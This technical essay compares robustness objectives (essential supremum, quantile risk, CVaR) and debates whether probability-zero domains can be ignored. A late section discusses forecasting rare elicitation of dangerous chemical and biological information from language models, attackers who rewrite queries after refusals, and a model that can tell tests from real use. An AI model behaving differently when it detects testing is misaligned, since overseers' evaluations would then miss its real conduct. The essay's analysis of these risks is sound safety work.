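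The argument also depends on $h$ reaching zero only when the spread does. The default width meets this condition, but Silverman's rule, which is also common, can fail it. Silverman's rule uses the interquartile range when that range is small, and the range is zero if nine out of ten domains have the same risk, however high the risk of the tenth.

### When equal risks identify the causal predictor

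Why would anyone want equal risks at the price of higher ones? One answer is that a predictor may rely on a clue that works in the training domains and fails elsewhere, and unequal risks can reveal it. Eastwood and colleagues illustrate this with a feature $X_1$ that causes $Y$ and a feature $X_2$ that $Y$ causes:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. A linear predictor $\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2$ has squared-error risk

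$$(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+\beta_2^2\sigma_2^2.$$

If only $\sigma_2$ varies across domains, the risk is constant only when $\beta_2=0$, and setting $\beta_1=1$ then makes it lowest. This is the causal predictor, which uses $X_1$ alone. In a simulation with 1,000 domains and 200,000 samples in each, the learned weights approached these values as $\alpha$ tended to 1. The predictor trained with each $\alpha$ also had the lowest risk at that quantile.

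If only $\sigma_Y$ varies, equal risks require $\beta_2=1$, and the best predictor with equal risks uses only the effect, $X_2$. Its risk is $\sigma_2^2$ in every domain, while the causal predictor's risk, $\sigma_Y^2$, can be arbitrarily large. The algorithm therefore finds the more dependable predictor but not the cause. If both $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_Y$ vary, no linear predictor has equal risks.

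The paper also says, mistakenly, that if only $\sigma_1$ varies and $\sigma_Y<\sigma_2$, the causal predictor has the lowest constant risk. With $\sigma_Y^2=1$ and $\sigma_2^2=2$, the causal predictor has risk 1, but weights of $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$ give a risk of $\tfrac23$ in every domain.

The general theorem avoids the error by requiring that $Y$ be a linear function of the features plus noise, that the predictors be linear, that the loss be the squared error, and that the causal predictor have the same risk in every domain. It also requires that no other linear predictor have a constant risk as low as the causal predictor's. This last condition holds, for example, if some training domain shifts each feature that is an effect of $Y$ and the remaining features are not redundant. Earlier results of this kind required a separate change to every feature. These conditions are still strong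 for photographs or patient records.

### What the generalization bound says

A model can lower the estimated quantile by fitting its particular training domains, so Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all predictors in $\mathcal F$ at once. With high probability,

$$q_{\alpha-\varepsilon_2}(f)\ \le\ \hat q_\alpha(f)+\varepsilon_1,$$

where $\hat q_\alpha$ is the estimated quantile. The error $\varepsilon_1$ shrinks with more data per domain and $\varepsilon_2$ with more domains. (A simplified version in the main text bounds the difference in both directions, but the proof gives only this one.) The bound makes no assumption about how domains differ, apart from their being independent draws from $Q$.

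The guarantee requires a very large number of domains. Leaving aside errors within domains, the failure probability is bounded by $8\mathcal N e^{-m\varepsilon^2/64}$, where $m$ is the number of domains, $\varepsilon$ is one part of $\varepsilon_2$ and $\mathcal N$ measures the variety of estimated risk distributions that the predictors can produce. Even with $\mathcal N=1$, reducing this bound to 5% at $\varepsilon=0.05$ takes about 130,000 domains. With the 243 training cameras, the bound is below 1 only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.74, so at $\alpha=0.9$ it gives no guarantee for quantiles above 0.16. The paper accepts that with few domains $\alpha$ still controls caution but has a less precise meaning, which makes it a tuning parameter.

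### Experiments across domains

Eastwood and colleagues began their 2022 experiments with ColoredMNIST, where a network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Red digits belong to the first class 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The digit's shape gives the right class 75% of the time in all three.

Colour is the better clue in both training domains, so minimising the larger of the two training risks, as GroupDRO does, does not discourage its use. GroupDRO reached 29.0% accuracy on the test domain, and ordinary training reached 27.9%. EQRM reached 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits. V-REx, an earlier method that penalises the variance of the training risks, did about as well, at 71.6%. Both EQRM and V-REx needed a period of ordinary training first. From a random start, EQRM reached only 53.4% and V-REx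 55.2%.

EQRM succeeded here by equalising risks rather than by ignoring rare domains. The values of $\alpha$ ran from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$, which cannot be meaningful probabilities with two training domains and instead act as weights on the spread of the risks. The researchers also chose every method's settings using performance in the test domain, as earlier work on this dataset had done, but a developer facing an unknown domain could not do this.

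The wildlife data are a better test of quantiles because they have 48 test cameras.

| Training method | Mean risk | Median | 90% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

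GroupDRO targets the maximum over training domains, but it had a higher maximum than ordinary training. EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ had the lowest maximum. In the simulation, each $\alpha$ did best at its own quantile, but that pattern did not hold here, since $\alpha=0.9$ beat $\alpha=0.5$ even at the median. The EQRM models also started from the finished ordinary model, so some of the improvement may come from extra training.

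On OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of molecules with 43,793 test domains, EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ reduced the maximum risk from 16.04 under ordinary training to 7.16. The mean rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053, and the 99% quantile fell from 0.49 to 0.46. The domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the maximum may reflect only a few molecules. The published GroupDRO quantiles for this dataset cannot be right, because the smallest and largest, 0.091 and 5.54, are exactly the same as for the cameras. This error does not affect the comparison between EQRM and ordinary training.

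The last test used five image datasets from the DomainBed benchmark, each with four or six domains. EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training, 60.9% for GroupDRO and 64.6% for CORAL, which aligns the statistics of features across domains. With so few domains, the test compares only averages, and it shows little except that EQRM did not lower average accuracy relative to ordinary training.

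### How bad are the excluded domains?

A quantile does not depend on how high the risk is in the domains it excludes. Suppose one predictor errs on 10% of patients in each of 100 equally likely hospitals. Another errs on 9% in 95 hospitals and on every patient in the other five. At $\alpha=0.95$ the second predictor has the lower quantile risk, 0.09 against 0.10. Training may even push a predictor towards such a solution, since raising the risk in the five hospitals does not raise the quantile.

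Conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho$, fixes this by averaging the risk over the worst fraction $\rho$ of domains. At $\rho=0.05$ it is 0.10 for the first predictor and 1 for the second. It is always at least the quantile risk at $\alpha=1-\rho$. It equals the mean risk at $\rho=1$ and approaches the essential supremum as $\rho$ tends to 0.

CVaR also removes the jump. If C has probability $p\le\rho$ in the three-domain example, and $\rho$ is at most 0.3, then for predictor $f$

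$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=0.3+0.6\,\frac p\rho.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $\rho=0.01$ this is 0.36, so $f$ still beats $g$. Predictor $g$ becomes better when $\rho$ falls below 0.006. A rare domain now counts in proportion to its probability and severity, though one of probability zero still has no effect.

For training, the useful formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)=\min_a\Big\{a+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E\big[\max(L-a,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

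For a continuous distribution, the expression is lowest where $\Pr(L>a)=\rho$, so the best $a$ is the quantile. The expression is convex in $a$, and a gradient method can minimise it over $a$ and the model's weights together. For $m$ equally weighted training domains, $\rho=1/m$ gives the sampled maximum. This objective seems to me the better default when failures in the tail differ greatly in severity, as they do for patients.

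### Most perturbations instead of all

Robey and colleagues apply the same relaxation to single inputs. Their $\rho$-essential supremum is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$ when a perturbation is drawn at random. It is the quantile at $\alpha=1-\rho$, and $\rho=0$ gives the essential supremum. They minimise its average over the data during training. Under the 0–1 loss, an input counts as a failure only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations.

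They consider an example in which two classes follow Gaussian distributions with unit variance around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and perturbations are uniform on a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For any fixed $\rho$ in $(0,\tfrac12]$, the gap between the best probabilistically robust risk of a linear classifier and the lowest ordinary error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension $d$ grows, but at $\rho=0$ it does not shrink.

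With equally common classes, $\|\mu\|=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $d=784$, the lowest ordinary error is 2.3%, the best worst-case risk is 15.9% and the best risk at $\rho=0.01$ is about 2.8%. The same classifier achieves all three, because when the classes are equally common, the best linear rule is to check which side of the midpoint an input lies on. The risk at $\rho=0.01$ is low only because random perturbations in high dimensions rarely point towards the boundary, not because the classifier is harder to attack.

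Robey and colleagues also construct, for any $\rho_0<\tfrac12$, a family of classifiers that needs on the order of $\log(1/\rho_0)$ samples to learn at $\rho=0$ but only a constant number for $\rho$ between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$. This proves that the saving is possible, but not that it is typical. However, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that some families with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, cannot be learned under the $\rho$-robust loss if the learner must return a classifier from the family, though such families are always learnable for ordinary error.

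The hard threshold at $\rho$ causes the difficulty. These families are provably learnable, with close to the ordinary number of samples, when the loss changes at a bounded rate with the share $t$ of mislabelled perturbations. CVaR meets this condition for any fixed $\rho>0$, because under the 0–1 loss it equals $\min(t/\rho,1)$.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In practice, Robey and colleagues train with CVaR. For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts the threshold $a$ for a few steps, and then updates the network using only the losses above $a$. It takes less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't search for the worst perturbation.

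In their 2022 results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range. The last column gives the share of test images for which the network correctly labelled at least 99 of 100 randomly perturbed copies.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
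| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training kept nearly all the ordinary accuracy and had the highest score in the last column, by 5.65 points (the paper reports more than six). It gave no protection against a deliberate attack. On MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, its accuracy under attack was 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for PGD training. This weakness matters if an attacker chooses the perturbations, but not if they come from a random source such as sensor noise.

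In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert and colleagues reran the method with the original code and settings and got weaker results. Their best score in the last column was 81.57%, with training at $\rho=0.5$, which was below the scores of both adversarial methods. Training at $\rho=0.01$ gave 69.96%. They selected models by accuracy on unaltered images, which may explain part of the difference.

The number of draws is another likely problem. The rerun used 20 perturbations per image, and the worst 1% of 20 draws is less than one draw. The estimated CVaR is therefore the largest of the 20 losses, and the algorithm behaves the same at $\rho=0.01$ as at any other value up to 0.05, except for its step sizes.

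### Zero loss for a misclassified input

The essential supremum can already give zero loss to a mislabelled data point, and the $\rho$-essential supremum makes this defect worse. With $\rho>0$, the mistakes around the point can fill a region of positive volume rather than only a null set, and in high dimensions that region can span most of the ball's width. In 784 dimensions, an inner ball with 99.4% of the radius holds less than 1% of the volume, so at $\rho=0.01$ a classifier could mislabel everything in it and still have zero loss.

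Bungert and colleagues correct this by returning to the split of worst-case risk into ordinary error and a boundary term. They keep the ordinary error and soften only the boundary term. Write $t_f(x,y)$ for the share of perturbations of $x$ that $f$ gives a label other than $y$. The corrected risk is

$$\Pr\big(f(x)\ne y\big)+\Pr\big(f(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ t_f(x,y)>\rho\big).$$

Every misclassified input now has a loss of 1. The second term counts correctly labelled inputs that lie too close to the other label, so it acts as a measure of the boundary's length, or perimeter. Near a flat boundary, at most half the ball around a correctly labelled input lies on the wrong side, so with uniform perturbations, $\rho\ge\tfrac12$ removes the penalty there.

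The version for training replaces the threshold with $\min(t_f/\rho,1)$, which means taking the larger of the ordinary loss and the CVaR for each input. Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists for this version, but they have no such proof for the hard threshold. With the hard threshold, two overlapping balls can have infinitely many optimal classifiers that divide the overlap into ever finer stripes, and these do not converge to a classifier.

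As $\rho$ tends to 0, the lowest achievable values of the original and corrected CVaR risks both tend to the lowest worst-case risk if $\mathcal F$ contains all Borel classifiers and the perturbation distributions meet the conditions for equality at $\rho=0$. The classifiers themselves may not approach one that is optimal in the worst case unless the perturbations include nearby data points, as in the earlier example with data at 0, 1 and 3.

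The two versions differ when $\rho$ is large. The formula $\min(t_f/\rho,1)$ is also defined for $\rho$ above 1, and it tends to zero as $\rho$ grows. In that limit the corrected risk becomes the ordinary error, while the original becomes zero for every classifier. At $\rho=1$ the original is the average error under random perturbations. It therefore interpolates between worst-case training and training on noisy data, but does not give ordinary training for any $\rho$.

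In experiments the correction made little difference. On CIFAR-10 at $\rho=0.3$, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 89.97% to 90.43% and accuracy under attack from 7.20% to 11.80%. At $\rho=0.01$ it lowered both slightly. Bungert and colleagues also tested 100 perturbations of each image that a network misclassified. For the vast majority of these images, the network misclassified every perturbation too, but for some it labelled most perturbations correctly. They found no strong evidence that the correction made such images rarer, which they attribute to the rough estimate of CVaR from a few draws. Their guarantee against such points also covers only exact minimisers at $\rho=0$, so it does not apply to networks trained at $\rho=0.01$.

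## Whether probability-zero domains can safely be ignored

The essential supremum, quantile risk and CVaR all leave out any domain to which $Q$ gives probability zero. The argument that this is safe has three premises:

1. Training should give up nothing to guard against domains that cannot occur.
2. A domain with probability zero under $Q$ cannot occur.
3. The domains that a predictor meets in use are random draws from $Q$.

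### Why training has to leave some domains out

Guarding against a domain that never occurs sacrifices performance for no benefit. In the three-domain example, choosing $g$ over $f$ does this if C never occurs.

A stronger reason is that no predictor can have a useful guarantee for arbitrary domains. Eastwood and colleagues call such generalization impossible, and Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, make the same point about unrestricted test distributions. To see this with two labels, take any domain and swap the labels of all its examples. A classifier's error rates in the original and swapped domains add up to 1, so at least one of them is $\tfrac12$ or more. Adding the swapped version of a single hospital to $\mathcal{E}$ therefore rules out any worst-case risk below $\tfrac12$. If $\mathcal{E}$ contains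 every possible data distribution, each classifier is wrong on every example in some domain, so all classifiers have a worst-case risk of 1 and the objective cannot distinguish between them.

Training must leave out some domains, and a probability distribution is a less arbitrary way to choose them than a developer's hunch. Eastwood and colleagues point to precedents in control theory and in smoothed analysis, which judges an algorithm by its performance after small random changes to its input. Researchers in both fields accept guarantees that hold with high probability because worst-case guarantees are too cautious or too hard to compute. This is a good reason to leave out domains that almost certainly won't turn up, but it applies to probability-zero domains only if they almost certainly won't turn up either.

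### Possible events with probability zero

Premise 2 is false as it stands because, under a uniform distribution over rotation angles, each angle has probability zero, yet every draw produces one of them.

Some philosophers would make it safe to ignore probability-zero domains by requiring a rational person to give every possible event positive probability, a condition called regularity. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than $1/n$ for every positive whole number $n$. If every possible domain had at least an infinitesimal probability, a bound could hold with probability exactly 1 only if it held in every possible domain, so the essential supremum would equal the supremum.

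Infinitesimals conflict with symmetry, however. Consider the angles of 1, 2, 3, … radians, which are all different directions because $\pi$ is irrational. Turning this set by one radian gives 2, 3, 4, …, the same set without the angle 1. If turning a set never changes its probability, the two sets are equally probable. But the probability of the larger set is that of the smaller set plus that of the angle 1, so the angle 1 must have probability zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* establishes this kind of conflict for simple, bounded and countable sets of outcomes. Timothy Williamson's *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* (2007) gives a similar argument about coin tosses. Getting heads on every toss is half as probable as getting heads on every toss from the second onward. But both events are endless runs of heads, of the same kind,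 so their probabilities should be equal and both must be zero.

In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek also rejects regularity. He cites Alexander Pruss's proof that regularity fails whenever there are more possibilities than available probability values, so even with a richer set of numbers, it fails for a large enough set of possibilities. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", such as genuine possibilities with probability zero or with no probability at all.

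Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, keeps ordinary real-valued probabilities and denies that probability alone has to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, since a full description of someone's uncertainty also includes the set of possibilities. An impossible event corresponds to the empty set, while "the angle is exactly 1" corresponds to a set with one member, even though both have probability zero. For domains, $\mathcal{E}$ records which are possible and $Q$ records how probable they are. The worst-case objective uses $\mathcal{E}$, while the essential supremum uses only $Q$ and so can't distinguish possible domains with probability zero from impossible ones.

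Researchers disagree about how far this extra information goes. Easwaran suggests ranking one event above another if it has a higher probability or strictly contains the other. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, tests this rule on a number drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. The intervals $[0.1,0.2]$ and $[0.8,0.9]$ are equally likely. If every possible point adds to an event's likelihood, removing the point 0.2 from the first interval should make it less likely than the second. But both still have probability 0.1 and neither contains the other, so the rule does not rank them. In *Not staying regular?* (2025), Thong shows that four plausible claims about such rankings are jointly inconsistent. These results are a problem for a complete theory of confidence, but they do not undermine the distinction between possible and impossible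 events that matters here, since Thong accepts that Easwaran's rule ranks every possible event above an impossible one.

Hájek's decision problem suggests a way to break ties in training. One option pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on $\tfrac12$ and otherwise nothing, and the other never pays. Both have an expected value of zero, but Hájek prefers the first because it is better in one possible case and worse in none. He had already argued in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that regularity conflicts with the standard theory of rational action. Similarly, suppose one digit classifier has risk 0.1 at every angle, and another differs only in having risk 0.9 at the angle 1. They tie under the average, the essential supremum, quantile risk and CVaR. A developer who breaks such ties by the supremum gets the better classifier without worsening the main objective. Exact ties are rare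 in practice, however, and the rule does little when lowering the supremum would worsen the main objective even slightly.

### Null sets fixed in advance

The argument needs only the weaker premise that, with probability one, a fresh draw from $Q$ lies outside any null set specified before the draw. The angle we draw also had probability zero, but nobody had specified it beforehand.

This is a form of Cournot's principle, which connects probabilities to real events. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* gives a version in which an event we pick out beforehand will not happen if its probability is zero or tiny. Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, calls an event practically certain if we select it before a long series of trials and it then happens in nearly all of them. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) explains that choosing events beforehand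 is not enough if we choose too many, because at least one may then be likely to happen even though each is improbable.

The essential supremum meets the condition when training ends before use begins. Later draws then cannot change the ignored set, which contains the domains where the trained predictor's risk exceeds its essential supremum. The order matters because someone who sees the angle before choosing among the earlier predictors $f_a$ can always pick the one that fails there, even though each $f_a$ fails only at the angle $a$.

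A null set also stays negligible however long the predictor remains in use. Kolmogorov doubted this in 1933, writing that an event of probability zero might still appear in a long enough series of experiments. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, shows that the remark is compatible with Kolmogorov's first five axioms, but only if the length of the series is not fixed in advance. In $n$ trials, the chance of seeing the event is at most a sum of $n$ zeros, which is zero. Kolmogorov's sixth axiom, which makes countable unions of null sets null, makes this probability zero for an infinite series too. By contrast, an event with probability one in a million has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million independent draws.

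The repaired premise is sound, but it puts all the weight on the claim that domains in use are draws from $Q$.

### Null events on a computer

Even a correct continuous $Q$ only approximates the distribution a computer samples from, because computers round numbers. A common method of drawing a random number between 0 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic returns one of $2^{24}$ evenly spaced values. The value $\tfrac12$ then has probability about $6\times10^{-8}$ and should appear about 60 times in a billion draws, while $\tfrac13$ never appears. If a predictor's risk spikes at exactly $\tfrac12$, its essential supremum under the computer's distribution therefore includes the spike. Every number a computer stores in this format is rational, so the earlier classifier that fails on every rational number would fail on every input.

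Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, studied a null event that affects training. Many networks use ReLU, the function $\max(0,x)$, which has no derivative at $x=0$, so software has to use some value there, usually 0. In exact arithmetic the choice should almost never matter, because an input is exactly zero only on a null set of network weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the value from 0 to 1 altered the computed gradients about half the time. The effect was systematic at 16 bits and disappeared at 64 bits. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, using 0 gave test accuracy more than ten percentage points higher than using 1, though this rests on two runs. A claim that an event has probability zero should therefore refer to the arithmetic the system uses.

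### Zeros estimated from too few domains

Developers rarely know $Q$. If they use the observed domains in its place, every unobserved domain gets probability zero. If a tenth of hospitals use a certain scanner, the chance that none of five randomly chosen hospitals uses it is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

If a modeller assigns $A$ probability zero, its probability given any evidence $B$ of positive probability is also zero, so ordinary evidence cannot raise it. Lewis and Skyrms used this to argue for regularity, since a person who assigned the zero would stubbornly refuse to believe $A$ whatever happened. Easwaran replies that more general theories of conditional probability let the probability of $A$ rise if the evidence itself had probability zero. That answers the philosophical objection, but a modeller whose evidence consists of ordinary patient records still could not raise the probability of $A$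 above zero.

Dwork and colleagues (2025) show what a learner can achieve when domains are drawn from $Q$. They fix an acceptable error $\tau$ and a margin, and assume that some classifier has error at most $\tau$ minus the margin in almost every domain. The number of domains a learner needs depends on their "domain shattering dimension". This is the size of the largest set of domains that the classifiers can split in every possible way, with error below $\tau$ minus the margin on one side and above $\tau$ on the other. The dimension is 1 if all domains are similar enough, and at most of order $d\log(1/\text{margin})$ for classifiers of VC dimension $d$.

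The learner's guarantee is weaker than the benchmark because it covers all but a share $\gamma$ of domains, for a chosen $\gamma>0$, whereas the benchmark allows failures only on a set of domains with probability zero. Finite samples can show that failures are rare, but not that their probability is zero.

### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

The difference between rare and impossible matters most for systems in heavy use. Suppose one query in 100,000 makes a language model misbehave. A test of 1,000 random queries will contain none of them 99% of the time, but a billion queries in deployment will include about 10,000.

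In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. They measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be positive even when the sampled answer is harmless. If we treat each query as a domain and $p$ as its risk, the largest $p$ among $n$ queries is the sampled maximum, and the quantile risk at $\alpha=1-1/n$ is the level that a share $1/n$ of queries reach or exceed.

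Their method extrapolates this quantile. It converts each $p$ to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, with the logarithm of the share of queries above each score on the other axis. If $\psi_n$ is the score that a share $1/n$ of queries exceed, the line is

$$\log\frac1n=a\psi_n+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints $b$ with the wrong sign in the second formula.) The slope $a$ is negative, and every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the level is $10^{-6}$ for the top 1% of queries and $10^{-4}$ for the top 0.1%. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ reduce it to about 1.78, so the forecast for the top 0.001% is $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. A behaviour that testers would almost never see becomes fairly easy to elicit with the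 worst of 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used tests of 900 queries to forecast the largest probability among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes the average error was larger, equivalent to a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions.

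These are good results for such a long extrapolation, and they show that a test with no failures can still contain information about failures. But the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution $Q$, so it can forecast failures on rare queries from $Q$ but not on queries that $Q$ omits.

### When conditions change

A distribution that was right during training can become wrong later. Jones and colleagues note that a trial release can bring test queries closer to real ones but cannot account for changes over time.

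The linear model of Kostin and colleagues shows why training data may not reveal the risk in a domain that has probability zero. An input is $X=\eta+A$, where $\eta$ is ordinary variation and $A$ is a shift that depends on the environment. The label is $Y=\beta^*X+\xi$, and the noise $\xi$ may be correlated with $\eta$. Suppose the shift is zero throughout training, all variables are Gaussian with mean zero, $X$ has variance 1, $Y$ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The training data then fit exactly with either $\beta^*=1$ and noise independent of $\eta$, or $\beta^*=0$ and correlated noise that accounts for the whole relation between $X$ and $Y$.

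The best predictor in training is $X$ itself, with a squared-error risk of 1. If the environment then changes so that $A$ has mean square 9, the risk stays at 1 under the first explanation but rises to 10 under the second. We cannot determine which will happen from data collected in the original environment, however much we have.

Kostin and colleagues report a related pattern in real gene-expression data. As the share of test data from unseen environments increased, the gap between the errors of existing robust methods and the best achievable error grew. Their own method, which allows for every explanation consistent with the training data, generalized better.

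### When someone chooses the domain

An adversary who can see a predictor can choose the domain instead of drawing it at random. If a digit classifier has risk 0.9 at one angle and 0.1 elsewhere, randomly drawn angles will almost surely never hit the bad one, but an adversary can pick it. Cournot's principle doesn't rule this out, because the null set was fixed in advance but the domain is not a draw from $Q$. Random and adversarial choices can also give very different results when the failure region has positive volume. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, the CVaR-trained network did best of all the networks against random perturbations but had almost no accuracy under attack.

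The misuse forecasts of Jones and colleagues cover only adversaries who do not adapt. In their experiments, a language model generated 100,000 queries independently from one fixed prompt. A person who studies each refusal and rewrites the next query changes the query distribution at every step. The forecast may be far too low for that person, even if it is accurate for the original queries.

Looking for the adversary's true distribution may not help. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) class attacks and strategic manipulation as a kind of uncertainty that more data cannot reduce. Galvan leaves open whether some experiments have no governing probability distribution at all. Hájek cites several philosophers who hold that people cannot assign probabilities to their own free choices while making them, though onlookers may be able to. A developer,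 as an onlooker, could assign probabilities to an attacker's choices but would have little reason to set any of them to zero.

A similar problem arises without an attacker if a language model can distinguish tests from real use. Then the tests never sample its behaviour under the conditions of real use, however many the developer runs.

### A domain distribution with full support

One remedy is to use a $Q$ with full support, for example by mixing the estimated $Q$ with a small share of a distribution spread over all of $\mathcal{E}$. Assif and colleagues assume full support because random sampling never explores regions where the distribution has zero probability.

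This corrects mistaken zeros within $\mathcal{E}$. It also makes premise 2 unnecessary for lower semicontinuous risks, because the essential supremum then equals the worst case and the objective no longer ignores any domain that could raise it. However, the objective is then as cautious as the worst case, however small the added share. Quantile risk ignores a share smaller than $1-\alpha$, so a developer who uses quantiles must decide both where to add probability and how much to add.

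Giving a new region positive weight doesn't provide data from it, so the developer still needs a simulator or real examples. Full support on $\mathcal{E}$ also doesn't cover a hospital or a type of query that nobody included in $\mathcal{E}$.

### A worst case over a stated set

A developer can also do without $Q$ and minimise the largest risk over an explicit set of domains, such as all rotations up to 30 degrees. The guarantee then holds for every domain in the set, whether it arises by chance, through gradual change or by an attacker's choice. This remedy replaces premises 2 and 3 and leaves only the judgement about which domains cannot occur. It is the natural choice when we can list an attacker's options.

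The linear example shows what the protection costs. Suppose we know only that $\beta^*$ lies between 0 and 1 and that the shift has mean square of at most 9. A predictor $\beta X$ has risk

$$1+(\beta-1)^2+9(\beta-\beta^*)^2$$

under the largest shift. The worst-case risk is lowest at $\beta=\tfrac12$, where it is 3.5 instead of the 10 that we risk with $\beta=1$. In the original environment, the same choice raises the risk from 1 to 1.25. That seems a good bargain if large shifts are plausible and a poor one if they are not.

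The stated set must also be correct. Kostin and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training gives about the same robustness as ordinary training when the perturbations in deployment differ from those in training. Whole domains add a difficulty because, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* stresses, the maximum covers domains from which the developer has no data. A stated set is therefore most useful when we also know how its members change the data, as we do for rotations but not for most hospitals.

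### A family of domain distributions

A developer can protect against a family of distributions instead of trusting one $Q$. This addresses premise 3, since only one member of the family has to be right. With the essential supremum, though, a single distribution can replace any finite or countable family: a mixture that gives every member positive weight. A bound holds with probability one under the mixture exactly when it does so under every member, so the mixture's essential supremum equals the supremum of the members' essential suprema. Families make more difference for averages and quantiles, which depend on how probable each domain is.

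Whether the family covers new domains depends on which distributions it contains. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) learns a distribution over data transformations and proves a guarantee for every test distribution within a Kullback–Leibler ball around it. The guarantee covers changes in how common the transformations are. It does not cover domains with probability zero under the learned distribution, because every distribution in the ball also gives them probability zero.

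With a broader family of distributions, there may be no single best predictor. Singh and colleagues rank one predictor above another only if its expected loss is at least as low under every distribution in the family. In the three-domain example, let the family contain one distribution that gives C probability zero and another that moves probability 0.5 from A to C. Predictor $f$ has the lower average risk under the first (0.16 against 0.4) and $g$ has the lower average risk under the second (0.4 against 0.56), so neither ranks above the other.

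One approach is to train a model over a continuous range of CVaR levels and let the person who uses it, such as a doctor, select a level at deployment. This makes sense when the doctor knows more about local conditions than the engineer does. But every level still aggregates risks from the training domains, so even the most cautious setting cannot account for a hospital unlike all of them.

Singh and colleagues also cite Peter Walley's objection to placing a probability distribution over distributions. On their reading, assuming such a distribution amounts to assuming that training and future data come from one common distribution. This is right for the average risk, which equals the ordinary risk under the mixture of all domains, but not for the essential supremum. Suppose half the domains contain only the label 0 and half only the label 1, with the same inputs. The mixture is the same as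 a single domain with labels decided by coin flips. A classifier that always answers 0 has an average risk of $\tfrac12$ in both cases, but its essential supremum is 1 with two kinds of domain and $\tfrac12$ with one. A distribution over domains therefore carries information that the mixture loses.
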